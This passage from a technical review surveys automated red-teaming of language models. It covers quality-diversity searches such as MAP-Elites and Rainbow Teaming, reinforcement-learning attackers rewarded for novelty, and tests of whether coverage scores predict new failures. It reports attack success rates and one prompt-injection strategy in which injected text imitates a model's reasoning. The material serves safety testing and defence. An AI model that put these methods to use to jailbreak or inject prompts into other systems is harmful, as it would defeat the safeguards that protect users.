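| Which known kinds of attack are untested? | Empty taxonomy cells, or empty reference clusters as in RACC | Reference set; number of prompts; labels per prompt |

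Only the measures in the last row show where a red team should aim its next prompts. The Vendi score is a useful supplement within a single cell or cluster, because coverage there would be the same for 50 rewordings of one attack as for 50 different attacks.

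## Searching for missing attacks with quality-diversity methods

When a category or cluster is empty, a red team knows what kind of attack is missing, but someone still has to write one that works. Quality-diversity search automates this. It looks for the best solution in each of many cells, rather than one best solution overall, and stores these solutions in a grid or list called the archive.

### How MAP-Elites works

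Most of this work builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. The analyst first chooses the descriptors, which are the properties that determine a prompt's cell, and a fitness score that measures how well the attack works. After placing some starting prompts in the archive, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random.
2. Mutate it, which means changing it to make a new prompt.
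3. Run the new prompt on the target model, then compute its fitness and its descriptors.
4. Put the new prompt in its cell if the cell is empty or if the prompt scores higher than the current occupant, called the elite. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the descriptors are topic (fraud or privacy) and technique (role-play or translation), which gives four cells. Fitness is the share of ten responses that are unsafe. The archive starts with a fraud role-play that scores 0.4 and a privacy translation that scores 0.1.

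| Round | Parent | New prompt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud role-play | Privacy role-play | 0.2 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Privacy role-play | Privacy translation | 0.3 | Replaces the elite at 0.1 |
| 3 | Fraud role-play | Fraud role-play, reworded | 0.3 | Discarded, because the elite scores 0.4 |

Three of the four cells now hold a prompt, so archive coverage is 75%. The QD-score, the sum of the elites' fitness values, is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9. A search for the single best attack would have discarded the privacy role-play because its fitness was 0.2, but that prompt led to a better translation attack in the next round. Researchers call such intermediate solutions stepping stones.

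### Rainbow Teaming

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied MAP-Elites to attack prompts. Their archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role-play.

Samvelyan and colleagues' version picks the target cell before it writes the prompt, and favours cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model called the mutator then rewrites the parent prompt twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its style. A judge model compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and to the cell's elite, and the search keeps the prompt that produced the more unsafe response. They prefer this comparison to a numerical score because once a prompt reaches the maximum score, a better prompt can't score higher.

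After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 prompts succeeded against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% succeeded against Mistral and Vicuna. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch without using the archive. It also did worse when it mutated prompts only within their own cells, so an attack from one category helps to find attacks in another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that the method later helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

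Choosing the cell in advance makes coverage harder to measure, because a prompt's label records what the algorithm requested and no classifier checks whether the mutator produced it. Samvelyan and colleagues avoided a classifier partly because classifiers make mistakes, but mutators make mistakes too. The archive therefore fills up largely because of how the algorithm assigns labels.

The categories also overlap, so one prompt can plausibly fit several cells. To limit repetition, the method discards a new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's, which removed about 24% of new prompts. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts across cells. The filter compares each prompt only with its parent, so prompts in distant cells can still be near-duplicates.

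### Larger archives and trained attackers

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps several prompts in each cell. Its mutator writes up to 20 candidates per iteration. A judge model estimates the probability that the response to each candidate is unsafe, and every candidate with a probability above 0.6 joins the cell. After 1,000 iterations, the archives held between 6,400 and 10,400 prompts on average, depending on the target model, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

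Both methods had diversity scores of about 0.84, measured as 1 minus self-BLEU. But Dang and colleagues computed RainbowPlus's score from only the best prompt in each cell, so it doesn't measure the diversity of the thousands of other prompts.

The RainbowPlus comparison of success rates also needs some caution. On Gemma 2 9B, Rainbow Teaming's prompts succeeded 3–14% of the time, while the best prompt from each RainbowPlus cell succeeded 66–91% of the time. The comparison used a mutator with 3 billion parameters, while the original Rainbow Teaming study used one with 70 billion, which may explain Rainbow Teaming's low success rate. RainbowPlus had a success rate of only 6% on HarmBench against GPT-4.1 Nano, compared with 20.5% for the rival method AutoDAN-Turbo.

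Wang and colleagues train attackers instead of mutating individual prompts. In their Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, four copies of the small model GPT-2 each specialise in some of the 11 attack styles. Every 400 training steps, out of 5,000, the method reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it already produces most. The reward for a prompt depends on whether it belongs to the requested cell as well as whether it works:

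reward = P(requested risk category) × P(requested style) × P(unsafe response)

Judge models estimate all three probabilities. On three target models, the trained attackers filled 96–98% of the 154 cells. Rainbow Teaming filled 40–66%, and GFlowNets, a training method that samples prompts in proportion to their reward, filled 74–80%. Rainbow Teaming's lower coverage is probably partly due to labelling, because judges decided which cell each prompt belonged to in this comparison.

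Coverage is high partly because the method rewards the attackers for filling the same cells that the score counts. The results don't depend entirely on one judge's style labels, though. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the styles with a model they hadn't used before, the QD-scores fell by only 2–10% and remained the highest. But coverage also counts cells filled by weak attacks. On Gemma 2 9B, the reported figures imply an average toxicity score of about 0.62 per filled cell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

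*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) searched over combinations of attack features instead of free text. The search space had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length bands. Mitra ran up to 30 generations of 30 prompts against GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an open-weight coding model.

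GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were vulnerable to different combinations, while Claude's responses were ambiguous throughout. But the judge only checked for refusal phrases, so a harmless answer could count as a successful attack.

The search filled 36 cells, or 17%, and plateaued after about 20 generations. Every prompt used the same generic request inside a template, so some cells may have stayed empty because their combination of strategy, encoding and length was impossible to produce, not because of anything about the target model.

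### Searching without a grid

Some methods pursue variety without fixed cells. One approach is to train attackers with rewards for novelty, and another is speciation, which groups similar prompts into "species" during the search and gives each group a chance to evolve. Shelar and Desell (2026) introduce a method of this kind, ToxSearch-S, in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*. It measures the distance between two prompts as

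d = 0.7 × (distance between text embeddings) + 0.3 × (distance between response scores)

The response scores are eight ratings from a moderation tool, so two similarly worded prompts can still be some distance apart if they produce different kinds of toxic response.

Each species has a leader, its highest-scoring member. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if that leader is close enough. Otherwise, it goes into a reserve pool and may later start a new species. Species merge when their leaders become similar. Each species keeps at most 25 members and stops supplying parents after seven generations without progress. These rules prevent one successful theme from taking over the population.

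Over five runs of 50 generations, the method formed 12–28 species per run. Peak toxicity was about 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without species, although Shelar and Desell also mention a maximum of 1.0. They didn't compare the method with MAP-Elites, so they can't say whether species work better than a grid.

In a follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested how the species depend on the distance measure and the clustering method. They compared distances from text embeddings with distances from an inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. They also compared clustering around leaders with incremental DBSCAN, a density-based method related to HDBSCAN.

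DBSCAN with embeddings formed 167 species from 3,139 saved prompts, and 1.7% of their members were off-topic. With the inference model, it formed only ten species. One held 96% of the assigned prompts, and 81% of all members across the ten were off-topic. DBSCAN can link prompt A to B and B to C even when A and C have little in common, so a few misleading links can merge unrelated topics.

Shelar and Desell then ran each version of the search ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. They defined fitness as a moderation tool's score for the model's response, reduced if the model refused.

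| Distance | Clustering | Median number of species | Median fitness of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | Leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
| Text embeddings | DBSCAN | 55 | 0.80 |
| Inference model | Leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Inference model | DBSCAN | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | – | 0.60 |

The version with two species tied for the highest fitness, but the differences between the leaders and DBSCAN were too uncertain to rank them. Its strongest attacks were narrow, since the 70 unassigned prompts scoring above 0.9 covered seven topics and 34 of them traced back to a single starting prompt. DBSCAN with embeddings had 21 species scoring above 0.9, covering 20 topics.

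The number of species is therefore a poor measure of either success or variety, and it can't be used as a coverage score without a fixed denominator.

### Using representation clusters as cells

Clusters from a reference set could provide that denominator. In 2018, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret published a version of MAP-Elites that replaces the grid with a chosen number of centroids and assigns each solution to the nearest one. This helps when there are many descriptors, because a grid with ten bins for each of 64 directions would have 10⁶⁴ cells, while the analyst can choose 100 centroids in the same space. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026), which applies quality-diversity search to text generation, cites this version.

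A red team could adapt it as follows:

1. Cluster the representations of the reference prompts and freeze the centroids.
2. Assign the existing test suite to these clusters, then choose one that is empty or has only weak attacks.
3. Give the mutator a successful prompt from another cluster, along with several reference prompts from the chosen cluster as examples of what to aim for.
4. Compute the new prompt's representation and assign it to the nearest centroid. If it is too far from all of them, put it in a reserve pool for a person to read.
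5. Sample several responses from the target model, and replace the cluster's elite if the new prompt succeeds more often.

Unlike Rainbow Teaming, this procedure checks which cluster each prompt ended up in. The mutator needs the examples in step 3 because a cluster number doesn't describe the prompts in the cluster.

The analyst could also learn the descriptors, for example by training a small network to compress each representation to two or three numbers and using those as the axes of a grid. Grillotti and Cully explored unsupervised descriptors in 2022, outside red teaming. Retraining the network during the search would move the cell boundaries, so the analyst couldn't compare coverage at the start and end.

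A brief literature search in December 2026 found no red-teaming study that uses activation clusters or learned descriptors as archive cells, though one may exist. The closest match is Shelar and Desell's method, in which species are based on text embeddings and change as the search for attacks proceeds.

The main difficulty is that every error in the representation would carry over to the search. For example, a role-play about fraud might fall in a role-play cluster and leave the fraud cluster empty. The mutator might also reach a new cluster just by adding words typical of that cluster to an old attack. Embedding a one-sentence summary of each request and labelling the technique separately would reduce both problems.

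### Filled cells and real risk

Archive coverage may be only weakly related to how many failures the search found. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divided prompts into 625 cells along two axes: how indirect the request is and how much authority the writer claims. They gave each search method 15,000 queries and counted a cell as failing if its harm score exceeded 0.5. The table compares MAP-Elites with PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly refines a prompt.

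| Target model | Search | Cells filled | Failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MAP-Elites | 63% | 370 |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 61% | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MAP-Elites | 36% | 146 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PAIR | 63% | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | MAP-Elites | 72% | 0 |
| GPT-5-Mini | PAIR | 59% | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells but found half as many failing ones. The highest coverage in the study was on GPT-5-Mini, with no failures. That result depends on the failure threshold, since scores on GPT-5-Mini averaged 0.47 and reached a maximum of exactly 0.50. At least one of the paper's numbers is wrong, because it reports 173 failing cells for another method on Llama 3 8B but coverage that amounts to only 45 cells.

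Neither axis describes what the prompt asks for, so a search could fill all 625 cells with requests about fraud. A full archive shows only that the search found a prompt for each of the designer's categories. Dang and colleagues acknowledge the need to choose dimensions by hand as a limitation of RainbowPlus.

A category can also contain more weaknesses than its elite reveals. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives, and tested it on the other three. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. They then ran a new search against the trained model, and 39% of the resulting prompts succeeded, even though the training data had included about 12 attacks for every cell. A red team that only reran its old archives would have judged the model almost completely safe.

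The opposite problem occurs when several cells hold versions of the same attack. *T-MAP* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to attack agents that can send email, run code and edit files. It warns that archive coverage is "not a definitive measure of true diversity", because an attacker could present the same series of actions in different styles. It therefore also counts the different sequences of tool calls that complete a harmful task. With 300 prompts in each of five environments, it succeeded in an average of 37 of the 64 cells but found only about 22 different sequences.

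Different sequences may exploit the same weakness, so a developer who can patch the model should also apply the same-fix rule to the filled cells.

### The case for fixed cells

Fixed, labelled cells are easier to interpret than clusters. A safety team can act on a report that hypothetical framing works when combined with a particular encoding, but it would have to work out what cluster 17 represents before acting on a report about it. The labels also stay the same when the model changes, so the team can repeat the search on each new version.

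Mitra (2026) did this with four generations of Google's Gemma models in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. The grid has six strategies, six encodings and eight slots for harm categories, or 288 cells. Mitra names only seven categories, so if the eighth slot is unused, coverage can't exceed 87.5%. Mitra ran the search three times per model, each time for 200 generations of 50 prompts. The table gives the average share of archived attacks that produced a harmful response.

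| Category | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 19% | 34% | 12% |
| Cybercrime | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |

Gemma 4 fixed Gemma 3's problems much more for cybercrime than for misinformation, although the overall rate suggests a general fix. This difference would have been harder to see if the clusters had no labels.

However, results can vary between runs that use the same cells. For copyright on Gemma 4, two runs found harmful responses in the equivalent of one of the category's 36 cells, while the third found them in 25. With only three runs per model, no difference between generations could reach statistical significance. The judge's labels are also uncertain, since a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful labels that Mitra checked.

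A team can use a labelled grid to run and report the search, then use reference clusters to check it. If the elites from 100 filled cells fall into only 15 of 80 clusters, many may be variants of the same attacks. Clusters that contain no prompt from the search may represent categories missing from the grid. The team can name those categories and add them as new cells, but it should report coverage for the old and new grids separately.

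## Training attackers to produce varied prompts

Quality-diversity search improves a store of individual prompts. A red team can instead train a language model to write attacks, then use it to produce as many new prompts as the team needs. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model responds, a classifier scores the response, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. An attacker trained only on that score tends to write nearly the same prompt repeatedly.

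### Why success alone narrows the attacks

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem early, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They tested a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and used Gopher to write the questions too. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of the attacker's half a million questions drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible".

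Training an attacker to maximize its average success rate does not reward variety. Suppose three prompts succeed 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Using them equally often gives an average success rate of 60%, while always using the first gives 90%. Any use of the other two lowers the average. Even if two prompts worked equally well, using both would not raise it.

Perez and colleagues limited the collapse with a KL penalty, which grows as the attacker's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. In theory, the best attacker under such a penalty writes prompt x with a probability proportional to

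π₀(x) exp(U(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, U(x) is the average score of the target's responses and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model writes the three prompts equally often, a β of 0.1 gives them shares of 73%, 27% and almost zero, with an average success rate of 87%. A β of 1 gives 42%, 38% and 19%, but the average falls to 71%. The penalty therefore buys variety at the cost of success. With a stronger penalty, Perez and colleagues obtained questions about as effective as those of paid human testers and about as varied by self-BLEU, measured on 2,598 questions per method.

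### Rewarding distance from past prompts

The KL penalty keeps the attacker close to the original model but doesn't reward it for trying anything new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, add rewards for novelty:

reward = U(x) + w₁N(x) + w₂S(x) − w₃ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − w₄ log π(x)

N(x) is minus the self-BLEU between x and all the attacker's earlier prompts. S(x) is minus the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of x and those prompts. The paper prints S(x) as a sum over the earlier prompts, but later work treats it as an average. The w₃ term is the KL penalty. The last term rewards randomness, since π(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x.

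The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters. Against another GPT-2, it succeeded about as often as attackers trained without the novelty rewards, and its prompts were more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often.

However, Hong and colleagues measured variety by self-BLEU and embedding distance, the two quantities they had rewarded. Their test of the separate reward terms is more informative. Rewarding only low self-BLEU also increased embedding distance, but making the attacker more random had no effect on self-BLEU.

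They also report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from Llama 2, which had produced none on an earlier benchmark. The four examples in the paper's main text are harmless questions about subjects such as careers and sport. In one, the classifier gives a toxicity probability of 94% to a response telling the user that a language model can't become a doctor. The classifier probably mislabeled some of the responses to the 196 prompts, so the attacker may have learned to find the classifier's weaknesses as well as the target's.

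### When the history grows

An average over the whole history becomes a poor measure of novelty as the history grows. Suppose the attacker has written 1,000 prompts and finds a new one, x, whose similarity to each of them is 0.2. The table shows the reward S(x) for writing x again, averaging first over the whole history and then over only the 16 most similar prompts.

| Copies of x already in the history | Whole history | 16 nearest prompts |
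|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.200 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.201 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.206 | −0.60 |
| 16 | −0.213 | −1.00 |

Suppose the attacker could instead write a new prompt with a similarity of 0.3 to everything in the history. With the whole-history average, this prompt would earn less than another copy of x until the history held 143 copies of x, or more than 14,000 if the history had started with 100,000 prompts. With the average over the 16 nearest prompts, the new prompt would earn more once the history held three copies, whichever size the history started at.

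Zhao and colleagues prove in general that when an attacker nearly repeats its last prompt, the whole-history reward changes by at most about 2/(t + 1), where t is the number of earlier prompts. This change shrinks towards zero as t grows. The nearest-neighbour reward falls almost to its minimum within k repeats, where k is the number of neighbours. The self-BLEU reward already penalises exact copies, so an attacker using the whole-history reward would have to reword its outlier prompt, but it could stay on the same subject.

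### Success as a constraint

DiveR-CT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, combines the nearest-neighbour reward with a limit on how much success counts:

maximise w₁N(x) + w₂S₁₆(x) − w₃ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − w₄ log π(x)

subject to: average U(x) ≥ τ

S₁₆(x) is the negative of the average cosine similarity between x and its 16 nearest past prompts, and τ is a threshold such as 0.7. A second constraint discourages gibberish. During training, an adjustable weight on success rises while the average score is below the threshold and falls once it is above. Raising a score from 0.83 to 0.96 then adds little to the attacker's reward, so novelty matters more. Because the constraint applies to the average, individual attacks can still score below the threshold.

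Zhao and colleagues ran each method three times, generating 512,000 prompts per run against a small GPT-2 model. In the table, higher numbers mean more variety. The researchers must have rescaled the Vendi score, since the usual version is never below 1.

| Training method | Attack success rate | 1 − self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
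| Curiosity | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, less weight on success | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |

Both novelty methods produce far more varied prompts than training for success alone. At matched success rates, DiveR-CT's prompts are more varied than those from the curiosity method, but only slightly by mean embedding distance. Again, the diversity measures overlap with the rewards, and both use the same embedding model. In one of the paper's tests, Zhao and colleagues computed the novelty reward from the whole history of prompts instead of the 16 nearest. Mean embedding distance rose from 0.39 to 0.41, while the other three diversity measures, including one based on shared n-grams, fell. These changes are small relative to the variation between runs, but they suggest that an attacker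 can improve the measure it trains on without its prompts becoming more varied in other ways.

Comparing the prompts with a human-written dataset gives a more independent check. At a success rate of 69%, DiveR-CT's prompts had a BLEU score (a measure of n-gram overlap) of 0.070 against prompts from a public safety dataset, and curiosity's scored 0.040. The untrained attacker's prompts scored 0.170 but almost never succeeded. Training had moved both attackers away from the kinds of request people write, and many of DiveR-CT's published examples are strange mixtures of insults, animals and food.

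These novelty rewards compare a prompt only with the attacker's own history, so they don't direct the attacker to regions that a red team has missed. A team could load its test suite into the history before training starts. The nearest-neighbour reward would then be low for any prompt close to one the team had already tried.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, have a different training goal, which *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes as generating each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward were the success rate, and the only three prompts succeeded 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, they would make up 50%, 44% and 6% of the output.

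The version that Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) use as a baseline in *Active Attacks* minimises

loss = (log π(x) + log Z − log R(x))²

with R(x) = π₀(x) exp(U(x)/β), where Z is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only if π(x) = R(x)/Z. This is the same distribution that the KL penalty produces in theory. The practical advantage is that a GFlowNet can keep learning from prompts stored earlier in training, so it is less likely to forget an attack that it has stopped writing.

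Proportional sampling still doesn't guarantee coverage. If 900 wordings of a fraud request and 100 wordings of a privacy request all work equally well, 90% of the samples will be about fraud. The attacker also can't sample a kind of attack it hasn't found. Yun and colleagues found that their GFlowNet concentrated on a few easy categories. Their three example prompts all ask how to find a person's location or home address.

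The embeddings of such prompts could still be far apart, so Yun and colleagues doubted that cosine distance was a good measure of variety. They introduced a category distance, which is 0 for two prompts in the same harm category and 1 otherwise. Its average over all pairs is essentially the Gini–Simpson index. By this measure, the prompts from the curiosity and GFlowNet attackers were much less varied than their cosine distances suggested.

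### Retraining the target

Active Attacks changes the target model during training. At regular intervals, Yun and colleagues fine-tune the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far. Those prompts then earn little reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. The researchers also reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its memory of past rewards, because otherwise it would start the next round specialised in attacks that no longer work. The default is five rounds, by which point variety had levelled off.

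To compare methods, they collected 1,024 prompts from each attacker, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the target to refuse them, and attacked that copy with prompts from all methods. The reinforcement-learning and GFlowNet attackers had the same number of reward queries. The table averages the results over four target models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Source of the fine-tuning prompts | Attacks blocked |
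|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% |
| Attacker trained for success only | 81% |
| Attacker with a novelty reward | 83% |
| GFlowNet | 91% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The novelty reward made almost no difference here, and the change was well within the variation between runs. This version rewarded only embedding distance, without the self-BLEU term that Hong and colleagues used, so the result may understate the benefit of curiosity rewards. Active Attacks did much better and added only about 6% to the training time.

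The paper's headline improvement, from 0.07% to 31.28%, compares results from two different tests. GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time on a model fine-tuned against Active Attacks, while Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on a model fine-tuned against GFlowNet. The second figure is good evidence that Active Attacks found weaknesses that fine-tuning against GFlowNet hadn't fixed. The paper calculates its more than 400-fold gain by dividing by the first figure, which is less than one success per thousand attempts, so a few more GFlowNet successes would greatly reduce the gain.

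The method is useful to a red team mainly because it partly applies the same-fix rule. If an attack still works after the target has learned to refuse all the earlier ones, the earlier fix didn't stop it, so it is more likely than another rewording to be a distinct failure. But fine-tuning can also make the target refuse too much, which would hide failures the attacker hasn't found yet. Yun and colleagues found that performance on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks don't include harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A red team should also rerun the later attacks on the original target, because the attacker found them on a modified one.

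### OpenAI's GPT-Red

OpenAI applied the idea of a changing target at a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). An attacker is trained alongside several defender models, which learn to resist its attacks. The attacker is an agent that can try a prompt on a defender, read the result and revise the prompt. The work focuses on prompt injection. Training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

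Wallace and colleagues reward the attacker for valid, successful attacks and rely on the range of defenders to keep the attacks varied. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies.

They judge variety mainly by reading the attacks, and report "strong diversity" even between attempts at the same task. They also trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many attacks didn't transfer, which shows that the attacker adapted to each defender. This is weaker evidence that its attacks on any one defender were varied, since an attacker with a single strategy for each defender would give the same result.

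The claim of novelty rests largely on one strategy, in which injected text imitates the target model's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues say it was new when they found it, and another group discovered it at about the same time. This is a judgement about the published literature, not a count of novel failures. Labelling GPT-Red's successful attacks with a taxonomy such as PIAtlas would give a figure that other teams could compare with their own.

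GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios from a 2025 competition than the human participants did. But Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses. Its success rate can't show whether it misses any, because an attacker can succeed in nearly every scenario with only a few kinds of attack.

### Novelty in the target's activations

A reward could also measure how novel a prompt is in the target model's internal representations. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to this. It adds a reward for the cosine distance between the target model's embeddings of the prompts in a training batch. The attacker's prompts made GPT-2-XL produce toxic text 31% of the time. Without the diversity reward, the attacker wrote little except the words "would" and "you", and none of its prompts produced toxic text.

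Casper and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3, using a separate text encoder because GPT-3's activations weren't available. Without the diversity reward, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. With it, the prompts differed but were mostly about US politics, and the researchers acknowledge that some collapse remained.

The reward compares prompts only within a batch, so an attacker could keep earning it by writing the same varied batch every time. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison using wording and text embeddings instead of activations. It ranks the prompts written for the same request by how different they are, and gives successful attacks up to one extra point for their rank. Failed attacks earn nothing for being different, but an attacker could still earn the bonus by repeating the same varied set of prompts. The *Jailbreak-R1* attacker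 has the highest diversity scores on all eight models tested, 0.96 to 0.99, but those scores use the same kinds of similarity as the reward.

Hong and colleagues compared curiosity with Casper and colleagues' method from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* and found that curiosity produced more varied prompts. But they describe that method as rewarding varied responses, while Casper and colleagues describe a reward for varied prompts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether novelty in activations is a useful reward.

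A stronger version would store activations from past prompts and reward each new prompt for its distance from the nearest stored ones. Superficial changes in wording and format also move activations, so the attacker could earn this reward without finding new kinds of attack. To guard against this, the trainer could reward only successful attacks and measure distance along safety directions. However, an attack that succeeds because it has little effect along those directions would then get no novelty reward.

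### Comparison with grid-based search

Hong et al., Zhao et al. and Yun et al. don't include a grid-based method such as Rainbow Teaming in their experiments, so their results don't show which approach finds more kinds of attack for the same number of queries. Zhao et al. argue that grids need categories designed by experts, while their attacker can start without them. This helps when nobody knows which categories to use, but it also means there is no list for checking what the attacker has missed.

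The closest evidence is the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier, in which GFlowNets filled more of the grid than Rainbow Teaming did. A trained attacker can evidently reach many labelled cells without using the grid as a guide. Attackers rewarded for reaching requested cells filled even more, which suggests that combining training with a grid works better than using either alone.

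Any comparison of the number of queries each method needs has to include those used in training. DiveR-CT uses 512,000 prompts per run, about 34 times the 15,000 queries that Munshi and colleagues allowed each search method. Once trained, an attacker can write more prompts with little further computation, so training is easier to justify for a team that needs thousands of prompts than for one that wants a single example in each empty cell.

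## Testing whether coverage predicts new failures

A red team could use a coverage score to rank attacks it already has, to choose training data for a defence, or to find failures that nobody has seen. Evidence that a score works for one use doesn't show that it works for the others. A score can rank working attacks first without finding any new ones, and a defence can improve because it trained on a wide range of familiar attacks. The 0.95 correlation between sparse-feature coverage and classifier performance, for instance, is evidence only about choosing training data.

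### Why suite size has to stay fixed

Larger suites tend to reach more clusters and find more failures, so coverage and failures can rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. Suppose attack prompts fall at random into ten equally common clusters, and each prompt has a 5% chance of revealing a new failure whatever its cluster. On average, a suite of 5 prompts reaches 4.1 clusters and finds 0.25 failures, a suite of 20 reaches 8.8 clusters and finds 1 failure, and a suite of 50 reaches almost all ten clusters and finds 2.5 failures. Coverage would predict failures well across these suites, but a team that spread its 20 prompts over more clusters would find no more failures on average.

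Software engineers had the same problem with code coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests, 1,000 at each of several fixed sizes (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). To measure how well a suite finds bugs, they used a tool that makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a changed copy if at least one of its tests fails on it.

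They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of suites that coverage and bug detection put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. Comparing only suites of the same size always lowered τ. For Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 depending on the size, and for Joda Time it fell to almost zero.

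Inozemtseva and Holmes also counted only the changes in code that a suite ran and calculated the share it detected. This measures how thoroughly a suite tests the code it reaches, and its correlation with coverage was generally low once suite size was fixed. For one program the correlation was negative (−0.35) even before size was fixed, meaning that suites that ran more code tended to detect a smaller share of the changes in it. A red team faces a similar trade-off, since spreading a fixed number of prompts over more clusters leaves fewer for each.

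Inozemtseva and Holmes excluded any change that none of the developers' tests detected, because they assumed it was harmless. This removed up to 35% of the changes in a program, some of which may have been real bugs that every test missed. A red team could easily make the same assumption by counting only the failures that its existing attacks can reveal.

Stricter kinds of code coverage didn't help either, because they ranked the suites almost identically (τ of 0.91 to 0.92 between kinds). If a team's coverage scores also agree this closely, it needs only the one that is easiest to compute.

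### Neuron coverage and image diversity

Pei and colleagues described neuron coverage as a good measure of how thoroughly a test suite exercises a network. They found that 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons, depending on which of three networks they tested. This result doesn't show that suites with higher coverage find more errors. Later work was less favourable, as the title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests.

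*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared neuron-based criteria with measures of how varied the inputs are, using four image datasets and five models. The best of these measures, geometric diversity, was a far better guide to how many faults a test set revealed than any of the coverage criteria. It is the determinant

G = det(V Vᵀ)

where each row of V is the feature vector of one image. For two images with vectors of length 1 and cosine similarity c, this is 1 − c², so it equals 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 0.96 when c is 0.2.

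A red team could compute the same quantity from text embeddings without access to the target model. But the determinant is zero if a suite contains exact duplicates or has more prompts than the embeddings have dimensions. With 384-dimensional embeddings, the team would have to remove duplicates and compare suites of at most 384 prompts.

A follow-up, *DeepGD* (2023), selects images by both diversity and the model's uncertainty. It found more faults than nine other selection methods and chose better images for retraining, but because it uses both criteria, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from diversity. These results are for images, not attack prompts, but a coverage score that needs the model's activations should at least beat a diversity measure that doesn't.

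### A fair test for red teaming

The earlier check on reference sets, which hides a known family of attacks to stand in for an unknown one, can also test a coverage score. Suppose a team has 1,200 attack prompts, 100 from each of twelve families such as role-play and translation. It could proceed as follows:

1. Run every prompt on the target model the same number of times, and group the successes into distinct failures under a rule that doesn't refer to the clusters.
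2. Choose a family to hide. Remove it from the reference set, the taxonomy and any data used to choose settings, but leave its prompts in the pool.
3. Have each selection method choose 120 prompts from the pool without seeing which ones succeeded.
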